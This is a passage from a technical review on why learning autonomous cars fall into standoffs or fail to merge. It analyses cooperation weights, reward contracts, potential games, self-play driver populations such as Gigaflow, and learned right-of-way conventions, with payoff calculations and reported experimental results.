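However, changing the cooperation weight c does not resolve mutual waiting in the two-car lane-change game. Both cars receive the same payoff x, so the weighted payoff is (1 − c)x + cx = x for every c.

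The weight can even make matters worse when going first pays more than going second. Take two cars at a gap wide enough for one. The first through earns 10 and the second earns 2. If both wait they earn nothing, and if both go they crash and lose 30 each. With a weight of c, going first is worth 10 − 8c and going second is worth 2 + 8c. If the other car goes with probability q, going is better than waiting when

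q < (10 − 8c) / 42

Suppose the cars have no way of telling which should go first. There is one equilibrium in which they behave alike, with each going at exactly this break-even probability:

| Cooperation weight c | Each car goes | Both wait | Both crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.8% | 58% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 14.3% | 73% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 91% | 0.2% |

More considerate cars crash less but wait for each other more. On a real road they would be able to choose again, so a larger weight would lengthen the standoff but not necessarily make it permanent. At every weight, there are still equilibria in which one car goes and the other waits. Cars that can read each other's movements, as Killing and colleagues' apparently could, may reach one of these equilibria.

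### Social value orientation on a motorway ramp

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person weighs their own interests against other people's. The basic model in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) has one weight for an agent's own reward and another for the rewards of others. Driving researchers often express both as a single angle φ:

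reward = own reward × cos φ + others' reward × sin φ

At φ = 0° the car is selfish, at 45° it values its own reward and the others' equally, and at 90° only the others' reward counts. The ratio of the weight on the others' reward to the weight on its own is tan φ, so a cooperation weight of 0.3 corresponds to about 23°, and 0.5 to 45°.

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained four cars with this reward on a simulated motorway, among 20 vehicles that followed standard models of human driving. Another vehicle had to join from a ramp. Given the starting positions, no single learning car could open a large enough gap. One had to slow down and hold back the traffic behind it, while those ahead had to speed up.

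The others' reward covered human drivers as well as learning cars, and included a bonus when the ramp vehicle merged. The bonus had roughly ten times as much influence as the other terms. To keep the traffic from changing too quickly, the algorithm updated one car's policy while the others stayed fixed, then copied the updated policy to all of them.

A human-driven vehicle on the ramp failed to merge in most test runs when the cars on the motorway were selfish. It failed in 12.2 per cent of runs when each car's reward also counted how the other cars and the human drivers fared. When only the gap-opening car had this reward, the failure rate was still 74.4 per cent. Although the altruistic cars sometimes slowed, both they and the human drivers travelled farther on average than in the runs with selfish cars.

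Toghi and colleagues then trained many groups at angles from 0° to 90° and looked for the angle with the lowest average of the crash and failed-merge rates. The best angle lay between the extremes, and crashes and failed merges became more common again near pure altruism.

In a companion study, *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that this happens because too much altruism prevents a car from learning basic driving skills. The formula makes this plausible, because at 90° a car's own speed and smoothness no longer count in its reward, so it has to learn to drive from its effects on others. The best results again came between the extremes, but the experiments did not test this explanation separately.

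The same study compared how two altruistic cars opened a gap for a vehicle merging from a ramp. The car that strongly favoured human drivers slowed down and held back the vehicles behind it until the ramp vehicle had merged. The car that favoured them weakly braked at first, then accelerated past the ramp vehicle. Both let it merge, but the first car gave up more distance.

All of this evidence concerns selfish refusal. In Toghi and colleagues' simulator, vehicles could not stop on the motorway or the ramp, and a vehicle that failed to merge hit a barrier. The researchers chose this rule to exclude solutions that required a full stop, but it also made a lasting standoff impossible. The poor results near 90° therefore cannot show whether very altruistic cars would wait for one another.

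### Learning how much neighbours should count

Finding the best angle by training a new group at every setting is slow. In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, Peng, Li and colleagues let the algorithm find it during training. Each car draws its angle from a bell-shaped distribution and learns from

own reward × cos φ + neighbours' average reward × sin φ

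where the neighbours are all the cars within a fixed radius. The algorithm then estimates how a slightly different distribution of angles would have changed this policy update, and whether the change would have raised the average reward of every car on the road. It shifts the distribution in the direction that helps. The team's average therefore influences the angle, while each car continues to learn from rewards close to it.

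Peng and colleagues trained populations of 10 to 40 cars in five simulated scenes, repeating each training run eight times. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their goals under four reward schemes:

| Scene | Own reward only | Neighbours' reward only | Average of all cars | Learned mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8 | 65.7 | 0 | 73.7 |
| Intersection | 60.5 | 66.8 | 0 | 79.0 |
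| Tollgate | 82.9 | 57.3 | 0 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 | 71.6 | 0 | 79.7 |
| Car park | 61.1 | 6.3 | 0 | 65.0 |

The learned mix did best everywhere, though its lead at the roundabout was smaller than the variation between training runs. Peng and colleagues say the all-car average failed completely because credit is difficult to assign under a full team reward.

The intersection results show that selfishness can itself cause a standoff. Cars trained by the competing methods tended to rush into the middle, where they crashed or jammed it so badly that none could get through. With the learned mix, cars gave way and queued, and in the car park some reversed to make space. Valuing the neighbours' progress plausibly helped here because the cars had been getting stuck by yielding too little.

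The 6.3 per cent success rate in the car park might come from the opposite fault, with every car leaving the space to the others. But Peng and colleagues do not describe what those cars did, and that rate does not distinguish crashed cars from stationary ones. They measured efficiency separately, as successes minus failures per unit of time, because a population could achieve a high success rate by driving very slowly. The learned mix also did best on that measure.

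One comparison complicates the case for the angle. When the researchers replaced the learned distribution with a fixed, narrow one centred on zero, the cars' rewards were almost purely selfish, yet their success rate at the tollgate was 60.5 per cent, compared with 82.9 per cent for the ordinary selfish learners. Such a small difference in reward is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so other parts of the training procedure must have affected the results too.

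### Contracts agreed before driving

Alternatively, designers can penalize a car for the harm it causes others. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) tested this with cars learning which route to take, adding a reward based on the extra travel time each car imposed on other drivers. On a small road network, the cars reached the best solution faster. The added reward doesn't change the equilibria, so, like potential-based shaping, it can help cars find a good one but can't eliminate a bad one, such as a standoff.

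Reward transfers between cars can change the equilibria if the cars commit to them beforehand. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define a formal contract as a rule that transfers reward between agents, depending on the situation and their actions. Whatever one agent gives up, the others receive. One agent proposes the contract, and it takes effect only if everyone accepts. The agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes the rewards for their actions.

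Their introductory example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with −2. They could instead sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If only one defects, both then receive −1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel and each still receives −2. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other does, so both agents receive −1 instead of −2, which gives them good reason to sign.

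Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the choice of contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state, including states that play never reaches. The agent proposing the contract must leave each of the others at least what they would get by refusing, so the most it can keep is the best possible total minus those amounts. It can keep that much by penalising every departure from the best joint policy, so it chooses a contract that does this.

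The proof assumes that every agent can observe the full state and that only one makes proposals. With two or more proposers, the result can fail. The proposer also keeps the whole gain, leaving the others no better off than if they had refused. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unfair.

A contract could end mutual waiting. Suppose car two in the two-car game agrees to give car one 1.5 units of reward whenever car two holds its speed. Holding speed next to a slowing car is then worth 0.5 to car two instead of 2. Making room is worth 1, so it is the better choice for car two whatever car one does. Car one can then learn to change lane, and the standoff is no longer an equilibrium.

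This payment is far smaller than the penalty on slowing, which would have to exceed 32 to remove the standoff. It works because it changes what the unhelpful car chooses to do, without requiring the other car to risk a crash. Christoffersen and colleagues did not test this kind of contract.

### Paying cars to let an ambulance through

Their driving experiment, Emergency Merge, concerns selfish refusal. Up to seven cars approach a merge with an ambulance behind them. The ambulance loses 100 at every step until it reaches the end of the road beyond the merge, while each car loses only 1. Cars that hurry to the merge hold the ambulance up badly, because their top speed is only a quarter of the ambulance's, so they help by slowing down.

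The ambulance proposes a price θ between 0 and 100. When it reaches the merge, it pays each car behind it θ times the distance between them, and each car still in front pays the ambulance by the same formula. The payment compensates a car for the time it loses by slowing, but stops depending on the car's position once the ambulance has passed. The car's own time penalty then gives it a reason to drive on again.

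Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents, five times each. Agents with contracts earned much more total reward than selfishly trained agents, and about as much as a central controller. Contracts also did better than gifting, in which agents can give away reward at each step. Gifting does not commit anyone in advance, and earlier work proved that it leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged.

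The success depended on a clear priority among the vehicles, one of which was an ambulance. Separate controllers handled the merging and prevented collisions. None of the cars had to judge whether a gap was safe, so the risk of a crash could not have taught them to wait.

A contract that pays for being behind could have the opposite effect between equal cars, because each would have more reason to wait for the other to go first and pay. In the narrow-gap example, suppose the first car through pays the second an amount t. Going first is then worth 10 − t and going second 2 + t. The two are equal at t = 4, and above that each car would rather be second. The break-even probability becomes (10 − t)/42, so t = 4 has the same effect as a cooperation weight of 0.5.

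### DRIVE and the exchange of reward differences

Contracts need someone to propose terms and set a price. DRIVE, a method presented by Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, uses differences in reward that the agents calculate as they go. After each step,

1. an agent whose result was at least as good as expected sends its reward to its neighbours;
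2. each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference;
3. both agents adjust their rewards by the difference.

For two cars with rewards r₁ and r₂, let Δ₁₂ be car two's average minus r₁, and Δ₂₁ car one's average minus r₂. A difference counts as zero if nobody sent the request that would produce it. The rewards used for learning are

car one: r₁ + Δ₁₂ − Δ₂₁

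car two: r₂ + Δ₂₁ − Δ₁₂

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a lone defector earns 0 and its partner −3. The defector reports its 0. If the partner's average is also −3, the partner replies with −3 − 0 = −3, and the adjustment swaps their payoffs, giving the defector −3 and the cooperator 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does. Altmann and colleagues prove this for the Prisoner's Dilemma in general, provided the agents follow the procedure honestly.

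DRIVE detects when one agent is doing well at another's expense, so it cannot help in this standoff, where both cars receive the same payoff. If each earns r and has the same average, Δ₁₂ and Δ₂₁ are equal. They cancel if both cars send a request, and both are zero if neither does, so each car's adjusted reward is still r and the two-car game is unchanged.

In the narrow-gap example, a full swap would encourage waiting. The car that goes first would receive 2 and the car that waits would receive 10, as with a cooperation weight of 1. Each car would go only if it estimated the other's chance of going at less than 4.8 per cent.

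Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and on two grid games about collecting coins and apples, running each experiment 20 times. Cooperation stayed high even when they rescaled the rewards during training, a change that disrupted methods with fixed payments. That would be useful in driving, where designers often change reward weights. But none of the tests involved cars, and a selfish agent can escape the penalty by not reporting its reward. False replies can also penalise an agent that did nothing wrong.

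### A potential game for choosing who goes first

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, coordinate cars by calculation instead of training. They treat an intersection as a potential game, in which one function, the potential, rises whenever a driver raises their own payoff by changing action. This potential scores the drivers' joint actions, unlike the potential in potential-based shaping, which scores states.

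Each car's payoff has one part that depends only on its own driving, such as progress and comfort, and one part for each other car it might meet. Each of these pair parts measures the time between the two cars reaching the point where their paths cross. The potential is the sum of every car's own part and every pair's part, with each pair counted once. If one car changes its action, its payoff and the potential change by the same amount, so the set of actions that gives the best potential is a Nash equilibrium.

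The system searches for the best joint plan and gives each automated car its action. The plan specifies who goes first, which directly addresses mutual waiting. The system also accounts for selfish human drivers. If one keeps accelerating when the system predicted braking, it raises its estimate of how much that driver values progress and instructs other cars to slow.

Improving the potential step by step does not necessarily lead to the global optimum or prevent deadlock, although Fang and colleagues argue that it does. In the two-car game, the shared payoff is itself a potential, but the cars cannot leave the standoff through improvements made by one car at a time. Fang and colleagues' algorithm adjusts all the cars' actions together, which makes such deadlocks easier to avoid, but it still improves an initial plan by small steps and could stop at a local optimum.

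In simulation, a run succeeded only if no vehicles crashed and all of them cleared the intersection within 40 seconds. Fang and colleagues' method succeeded in 93 per cent of runs when 37.5 per cent of the vehicles were automated, and in 99 per cent when all of them were. They compared it with six other methods, none of which had any collisions when every vehicle was automated. But as the share of automated vehicles rose, the success rates of five of the six fell, mainly because traffic moved more slowly.

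At full automation, then, runs failed only because vehicles did not get through in time. This closely resembles degenerate cooperation, and the 99 per cent success rate suggests that safe solutions usually existed. But these five methods used rules or planning, so joint learning cannot have caused the pattern.

Yan and Liu combine the potential-game idea with reinforcement learning. In one scene based on recorded traffic, their trained car started level with a human driver, slowed early to open a gap, and then merged. The human driver went for a smaller gap and later had to brake abruptly. Slowing first was part of completing the manoeuvre. However, two selected scenes are not enough to show how often the policy succeeds.

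Fang and colleagues also recorded a standoff between real cars. At a test site, two automated cars running a start-up's software and one car with a human driver approached an intersection. All three accelerated for about eight seconds, braked sharply at around ten seconds and stopped. The human driver soon went ahead, but the automated cars stayed where they were until their safety drivers took over at about 24 and 35 seconds.

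The researchers then ran their own method in a scene with three additional virtual vehicles, and all the vehicles got through. They present this as evidence that the method prevents deadlock, but the starting conditions were different, and the human driver now received speed recommendations, which the driver chose to follow after briefly considering accelerating. A fair comparison would run both systems repeatedly from the same starting positions and give the human driver the same information.

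## Training against cars with varied rewards and habits

The two automated cars that stayed put at Fang and colleagues' test site ran the same software, and the driver who moved first was human. In self-play, all the cars similarly share one policy. Once that policy waits, training includes almost no examples of a neighbour that makes room or goes first. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a self-play simulator, describes the method's main attraction as an automatic curriculum, in which the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. The same mechanism can make the traffic more hesitant when the policy becomes more hesitant.

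*SPACeR* (2025) warns of a related problem. Policies trained only with one another may diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. Varying the other cars is one response to both problems. It changes which cars a learning car meets, whereas CM3's curriculum changed what a car could already do when joint training began.

### How a few bold cars can prevent a standoff

In the two-car game, each car receives a penalty of 30 for a collision. Suppose instead that each car has its own collision penalty, C, chosen at random between 0 and 30, and that car one learns while car two still makes room half the time. Car one's average reward is then 5 − C/2 for changing lane and 1.5 for slowing. The 23 per cent of cars with a penalty below 7 learn to change lane.

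That is enough to teach car two to make room. Even with no collision penalty, car two does better by making room once car one changes lane in more than about 9 per cent of tries. After car two has learned this, the most cautious version of car one also gains by changing lane. The variety in penalties matters here, not just the lower average. If every car had a penalty of 15, changing lane would earn −2.5 on average, and car one would learn to slow down.

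Varied penalties can't undo a standoff that already exists. If car two never makes room, even a car with no collision penalty earns 0 by changing lane and 2 by slowing, so it slows. Partners with fixed habits could still help. With the original penalty of 30, car two should make room if more than one in 41 of the cars beside it change lane whether or not it does, so a share of 3 per cent would be enough.

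Slowing becomes the learning car's best choice again if more than 22 per cent of the cars in the target lane never make room for it and it cannot tell which ones they are.

### Tang's merging cars

An early study, *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2020), varied the other cars' habits but not their rewards. It trained cars on a double merge modelled on a satellite image of a real road. Each car shared the road with up to ten others, started in one of three places and had to reach one of three exits. Each controlled its own acceleration, steering and turn signals.

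Training had three stages:

1. The policy learned among rule-based drivers, which changed lane only when a gap met a fixed standard.
2. Rule-based drivers made up 30 per cent of the traffic, cars from the first stage another 30 per cent, and copies of the current policy the rest.
3. The mixture was 10 per cent rule-based drivers, 20 per cent first-stage cars, 30 per cent second-stage cars and 40 per cent copies of the current policy.

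Tang tested each driver in 250 runs per type of traffic. The figures are success and collision rates, in per cent:

| Driver | Rule-based traffic | Half rule-based, half first-stage cars | Third-stage mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 62.8 / 0.8 | not tested | not tested |
| First stage | 94.8 / 4.0 | 77.2 / 12.4 | not tested |
| Second stage | 96.0 / 3.6 | 91.2 / 4.4 | not tested |
| Third stage | 93.2 / 6.0 | 94.8 / 4.8 | 98.2 / 1.4 |

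Ordinary reinforcement learning had already reached 94.8 per cent successful merges before self-play began, and self-play brought no clear gain in purely rule-based traffic. Tang describes the result as a rise from 63 to over 98 per cent, but the 63 per cent is the rule-based drivers' success rate, and the two figures were measured in different traffic.

The middle column is a fairer comparison because all three trained drivers face the same traffic. Success in that column rose from 77.2 to 94.8 per cent, and the share of runs that ended in neither success nor a collision fell from 10.4 to 0.4 per cent. Those runs could include cars that waited too long or left the road. Tang's explanation is more about aggression than waiting. A car that trains among drivers who always yield learns to push in, which is dangerous among drivers who don't.

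Some of the gain may come from extra training, because Tang did not train a car for the same length of time with only rule-based drivers. The later cars had also already encountered the first-stage cars used in the test.

The reward also gave cars little reason to wait. A car earned 100 for arriving and 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, up to 15 metres per second. If the speed reward applied at each of the ten steps per second, a car earned about 1 for every metre it drove. Tang raised the collision penalty from 100 to 500 over the first 1,000 updates, so a merge could be worth attempting at a much higher risk of collision at the start of training than later. Knox and colleagues later suggested this kind of gradual increase, and PHASE also uses it.

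### Gigaflow's population of drivers

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) took the idea much further with a simulator called Gigaflow. One neural network drives every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 of them in each simulated world. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

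Each road user drives to a random goal through up to three intermediate waypoints. The main rewards and penalties are

- 1 for each waypoint and for the final goal;
- −(α + 0.1v) for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a random weight between 0 and 3;
- a random penalty between 0 and 3 for leaving the road;
- 0.0025 per second for moving along the lane at more than 2.5 metres per second;
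- −0.000025 per second while moving or accelerating.

Other reward terms cover comfort, lane position, reversing and red lights, and most of these also have random weights. At 10 metres per second, the penalty for a crash equals the reward for 1 to 4 waypoints, depending on α. If waiting earns nothing and going can earn only the next waypoint, the break-even crash risk is 50 per cent for the boldest cars and 20 per cent for the most cautious.

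The time penalty stops when a car stands still. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose this to make cars more likely to wait at lights and intersections. To discourage needless waiting, they rely partly on the reward for steady motion, which is the same for every car. They report that this reward helped them train policies that are better at avoiding gridlock, but they give no figures. The reward is small, since a car that kept moving for a whole six-minute episode would collect at most 0.9, less than it gets for one waypoint.

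Each car receives its own reward weights as an input but can't observe other cars' weights or goals, so it has to cope with neighbours that may yield or push in. Up to 5 per cent of cars are deliberately made to miss other vehicles occasionally, and up to 10 per cent to brake sharply at random moments. The aim is to train a driver that stays safe without needing others to cooperate. Training leaves out the defective cars' own experience, so the policy learns to deal with their faults without copying them.

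A test with a blocked motorway shows how merging developed. An accident closed all but one lane, and copies of the same policy had to squeeze into the open lane:

| Simulated steps of experience | Behaviour at the blockage |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | Some merge, but cars from the leftmost lane usually fail |
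| 10 billion | Cars from the left lane sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | All the cars get through without incident |

At 1 billion steps, the cars in the left lanes came close to meeting the three tests for degenerate cooperation. They avoided collisions but did not complete the merge, even though a safe way through existed, since the later policy used it. It is unclear whether they stopped and waited or failed in some other way. The problem disappeared with more training under the same reward, so a researcher who had stopped at 1 billion steps, a thousandth of the full run, might have wrongly blamed the reward.

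The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In a long test among 50 copies of itself, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). For this test, the researchers gave every car the maximum collision weight and removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement. Distance between incidents does not count standoffs directly, but cars that seldom moved could not have covered so many kilometres.

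One of Gigaflow's experiments measured unfinished trips in self-play. The training method normally discards about 80 per cent of its samples, keeping those where an action turned out much better or worse than expected. Without this filter, cars timed out on up to 5 per cent of their goals, even late in training. Most driving is uneventful, so the filter concentrates learning on rare events, which plausibly include difficult merges. Both versions used the same reward and random weights, so the extra time-outs came from the change in training method.

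### An attempt to reproduce Gigaflow

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce the approach, with the eventual aim of driving a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city, with 32 vehicles at a time in an area 200 metres square. Episodes lasted 20 to 40 seconds, and each vehicle had up to eight waypoints.

Their rewards follow Gigaflow's, in different proportions. A waypoint earns 0.25, and moving along the road at 2.5 metres per second or more earns up to 0.00025 per step. At ten steps a second, a car needs at least 100 seconds of steady motion to earn as much as it gets from one waypoint. Under the collision penalty given earlier, a crash at 10 metres per second subtracts twice the car's random weight from its reward. A car with a weight of 0.1 therefore loses the equivalent of less than one waypoint, a car with a weight of 0.5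 loses four, and a car with the maximum weight of 1 loses eight, the most it can collect in an episode. These figures leave out the later waypoints that the more cautious cars miss when a crash ends their run.

Sisask and colleagues tested the most cautious driver in the population by setting all the weights to their maximum. Measured in waypoints, its crash penalty is twice that of Gigaflow's most cautious driver.

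They trained two models. The first, called Deep Sets, summarises each group of nearby objects by keeping only the largest value of each feature. The second is a Transformer, which can compare the objects with one another. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, the models and Gigaflow became blocked at these rates per kilometre:

| Routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
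| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| LAV | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 1.36 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Gigaflow's cars never became blocked, but they ran out of time at rates between 0.02 and 0.07. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute a third of their policy's infractions in CARLA to gridlocks among the simulator's own vehicles.

Overall, Sisask and colleagues' policies became blocked in 17 per cent of scenarios. One cause was the standoff with an oncoming car described earlier. The other was tight turns, where the policies stopped halfway round even when they had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect these turns were too unlike those on the Tartu map.

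Gigaflow had several advantages that could explain the gap. It trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, its network had about 6 million weights compared with roughly 600,000 in each of the Tartu models, and its episodes lasted up to six minutes. It also trained on 9,500 years of driving, compared with 630 for Deep Sets and 57 for the Transformer.

However, experience alone does not explain the blocking, because the Transformer had an eleventh of Deep Sets' experience and still became blocked much less often. Both models trained with the same random rewards, so the difference most likely comes from how they process the scene. Random rewards were not enough to prevent blocking in either model.

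The standoffs look different when copies of the Transformer policy drive both cars. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and another on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. One car gave way in every encounter, and there were no collisions. In 59 per cent of encounters the main-road car gave way, contrary to the traffic rules. When the researchers hid the line marking where side-road traffic should yield, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

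The policy could therefore agree with a copy of itself on who goes first, but not always with CARLA's cars, which follow fixed rules. Sisask and colleagues list too much reliance on other vehicles' cooperation as a likely cause of their policies' poor results. Unlike Gigaflow, their training setup includes no cars that brake at random or fail to see others. Such cars might have reduced this reliance. The oncoming car in the standoff was not a learner, so the case shows a habit learned in self-play failing in unfamiliar traffic, not two learners learning to wait for each other.

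The policy could also make a required lane change. In all but one of 128 scenarios where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes before turning. But the description mentions no other traffic in these scenarios, so they may not have required negotiation.

### Self-play from camera images

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, from June 2026, applies random rewards to policies that drive from images. A teacher policy first learns by self-play from the exact positions of nearby vehicles, using randomly weighted Gigaflow-style rewards. A student policy then drives every car using simple rendered images. At each point, the simulator works out the path the teacher would have taken, and the student learns to copy it.

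The paper's formula applies the time penalty only to a car that is moving or accelerating, as in Gigaflow. A fully stopped car is therefore not penalized, even though the paper describes the penalty as a way to discourage stalling. Other reward terms have to get the car moving again, and the weight on steady motion is random and can be close to zero.

On HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real streets, the best student scored 38.5 on average, against 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision, the student scored 21.6 and the imitation-trained network 32.5. The researchers watched these runs and found that the self-play student yielded to its attackers and often got stuck, while the imitation-trained car tended to drive fast enough to escape them.

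They defend the cautious style on safety grounds, since the self-play car collided at an average of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the other car. That defence is fair for hostile traffic, where yielding may be sensible. But training with both bold and cautious partners did not stop the policy from getting stuck. The researchers tested it with the weights of a careful driver, including the maximum collision weight, and did not report whether a bolder setting would have got through.

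They also trained a simpler student with only one learning car per scene. It scored 30.1 on average, compared with 33.2 when the student drove every car. This comparison isolates the benefit of having the student control all the traffic, but not that of random rewards. Part of the gain may come from having more data, since every car in a scene then contributes to training.

### Which comparisons isolate varied rewards

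Gigaflow's researchers came closest to testing reward variation on its own. Using about 30 per cent of the full training budget, they trained versions of the system without particular features, including one without random reward weights and one in which the policy did not receive its weights as an input. They added up each version's shortfall from a perfect score on three benchmarks. This comparison varies the relevant features, but it measures general driving skill among other kinds of traffic. It does not separate crashes from waiting or count standoffs between copies of the policy.

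Sisask and colleagues measured whether the weights change how a trained car drives, which is a narrower question. Cars with collision weights below 0.1 were involved in about half of all collisions, although only 19 per cent of random pairs would include such a car. The weights therefore produced a mixture of bold and careful drivers. But Sisask and colleagues did not train a policy with fixed weights for comparison, so their results do not show whether meeting this mixture made cars less likely to freeze. Killing and colleagues, who drew cooperation weights at random, did not make this comparison either.

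Other kinds of variety can have large effects, so a comparison with fixed weights is more important. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) varied the number of maps used in self-play and tested the policies among rule-based drivers. The policy caused a collision in 42.8 per cent of tests when trained on 10 maps and 3.8 per cent when trained on 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the 10-map training lowered the rate to 33.1 per cent, but adding three hours lowered it only to 37.3 per cent. These results measure collisions, which a policy could reduce by waiting more.

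### Conventions that settle who goes first

Random weights do not settle which of two cars should go first, because neither can see the other's weight. A convention based on something both can observe can settle it. In the narrow-gap example, if the car that arrives first always goes and the other waits, neither gains by changing its behaviour. The first would get 0 instead of 10 by waiting, and the second would lose 30 instead of earning 2 by going.

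Cars do not have to follow the convention every time. If the later car pushed in 15 per cent of the time, the first car would still get an average reward of 4 by going and only 0.3 by waiting.

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, found that cars can learn such a convention without a reward for it. All their cars shared one policy and saw their surroundings through a simulated laser sensor. In the right-of-way experiment, they drove along fixed paths through an intersection copied from a real one and chose only their acceleration. By the end of training, cars respected the right of way of cars that had arrived before them about 85 per cent of the time. The share of cars reaching their destinations also rose during training.

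Each car earned a reward of 1 for arriving, lost 1 for a collision, and paid a penalty at every step in proportion to its remaining distance. Before discounting, a car that never moved would lose 1 over the episode, as much as in a crash. Pal and colleagues did not test whether the same convention appears when waiting isn't penalised, and since every car had the same reward, their results don't show the effect of varying rewards between cars.

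The experiments did vary the sensor's reliability and the number of cars. At an intersection with traffic lights, cars obeyed the signals more often when traffic was denser and when the sensor missed more of the surroundings. A car that sees the others clearly can sometimes cross safely on red, while one that sees poorly gains more from a signal that others also follow. When the sensor lost 75 per cent of its readings, however, the cars trained poorly and kept to their lanes less consistently.

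Conventions learned this way are partly arbitrary. The cars received the signals as numbers, not colours, and Pal and colleagues had to watch each trained policy to learn which number it treated as green. Two cars trained separately might therefore interpret the same signal in opposite ways, so both could treat their light as red and wait for each other.
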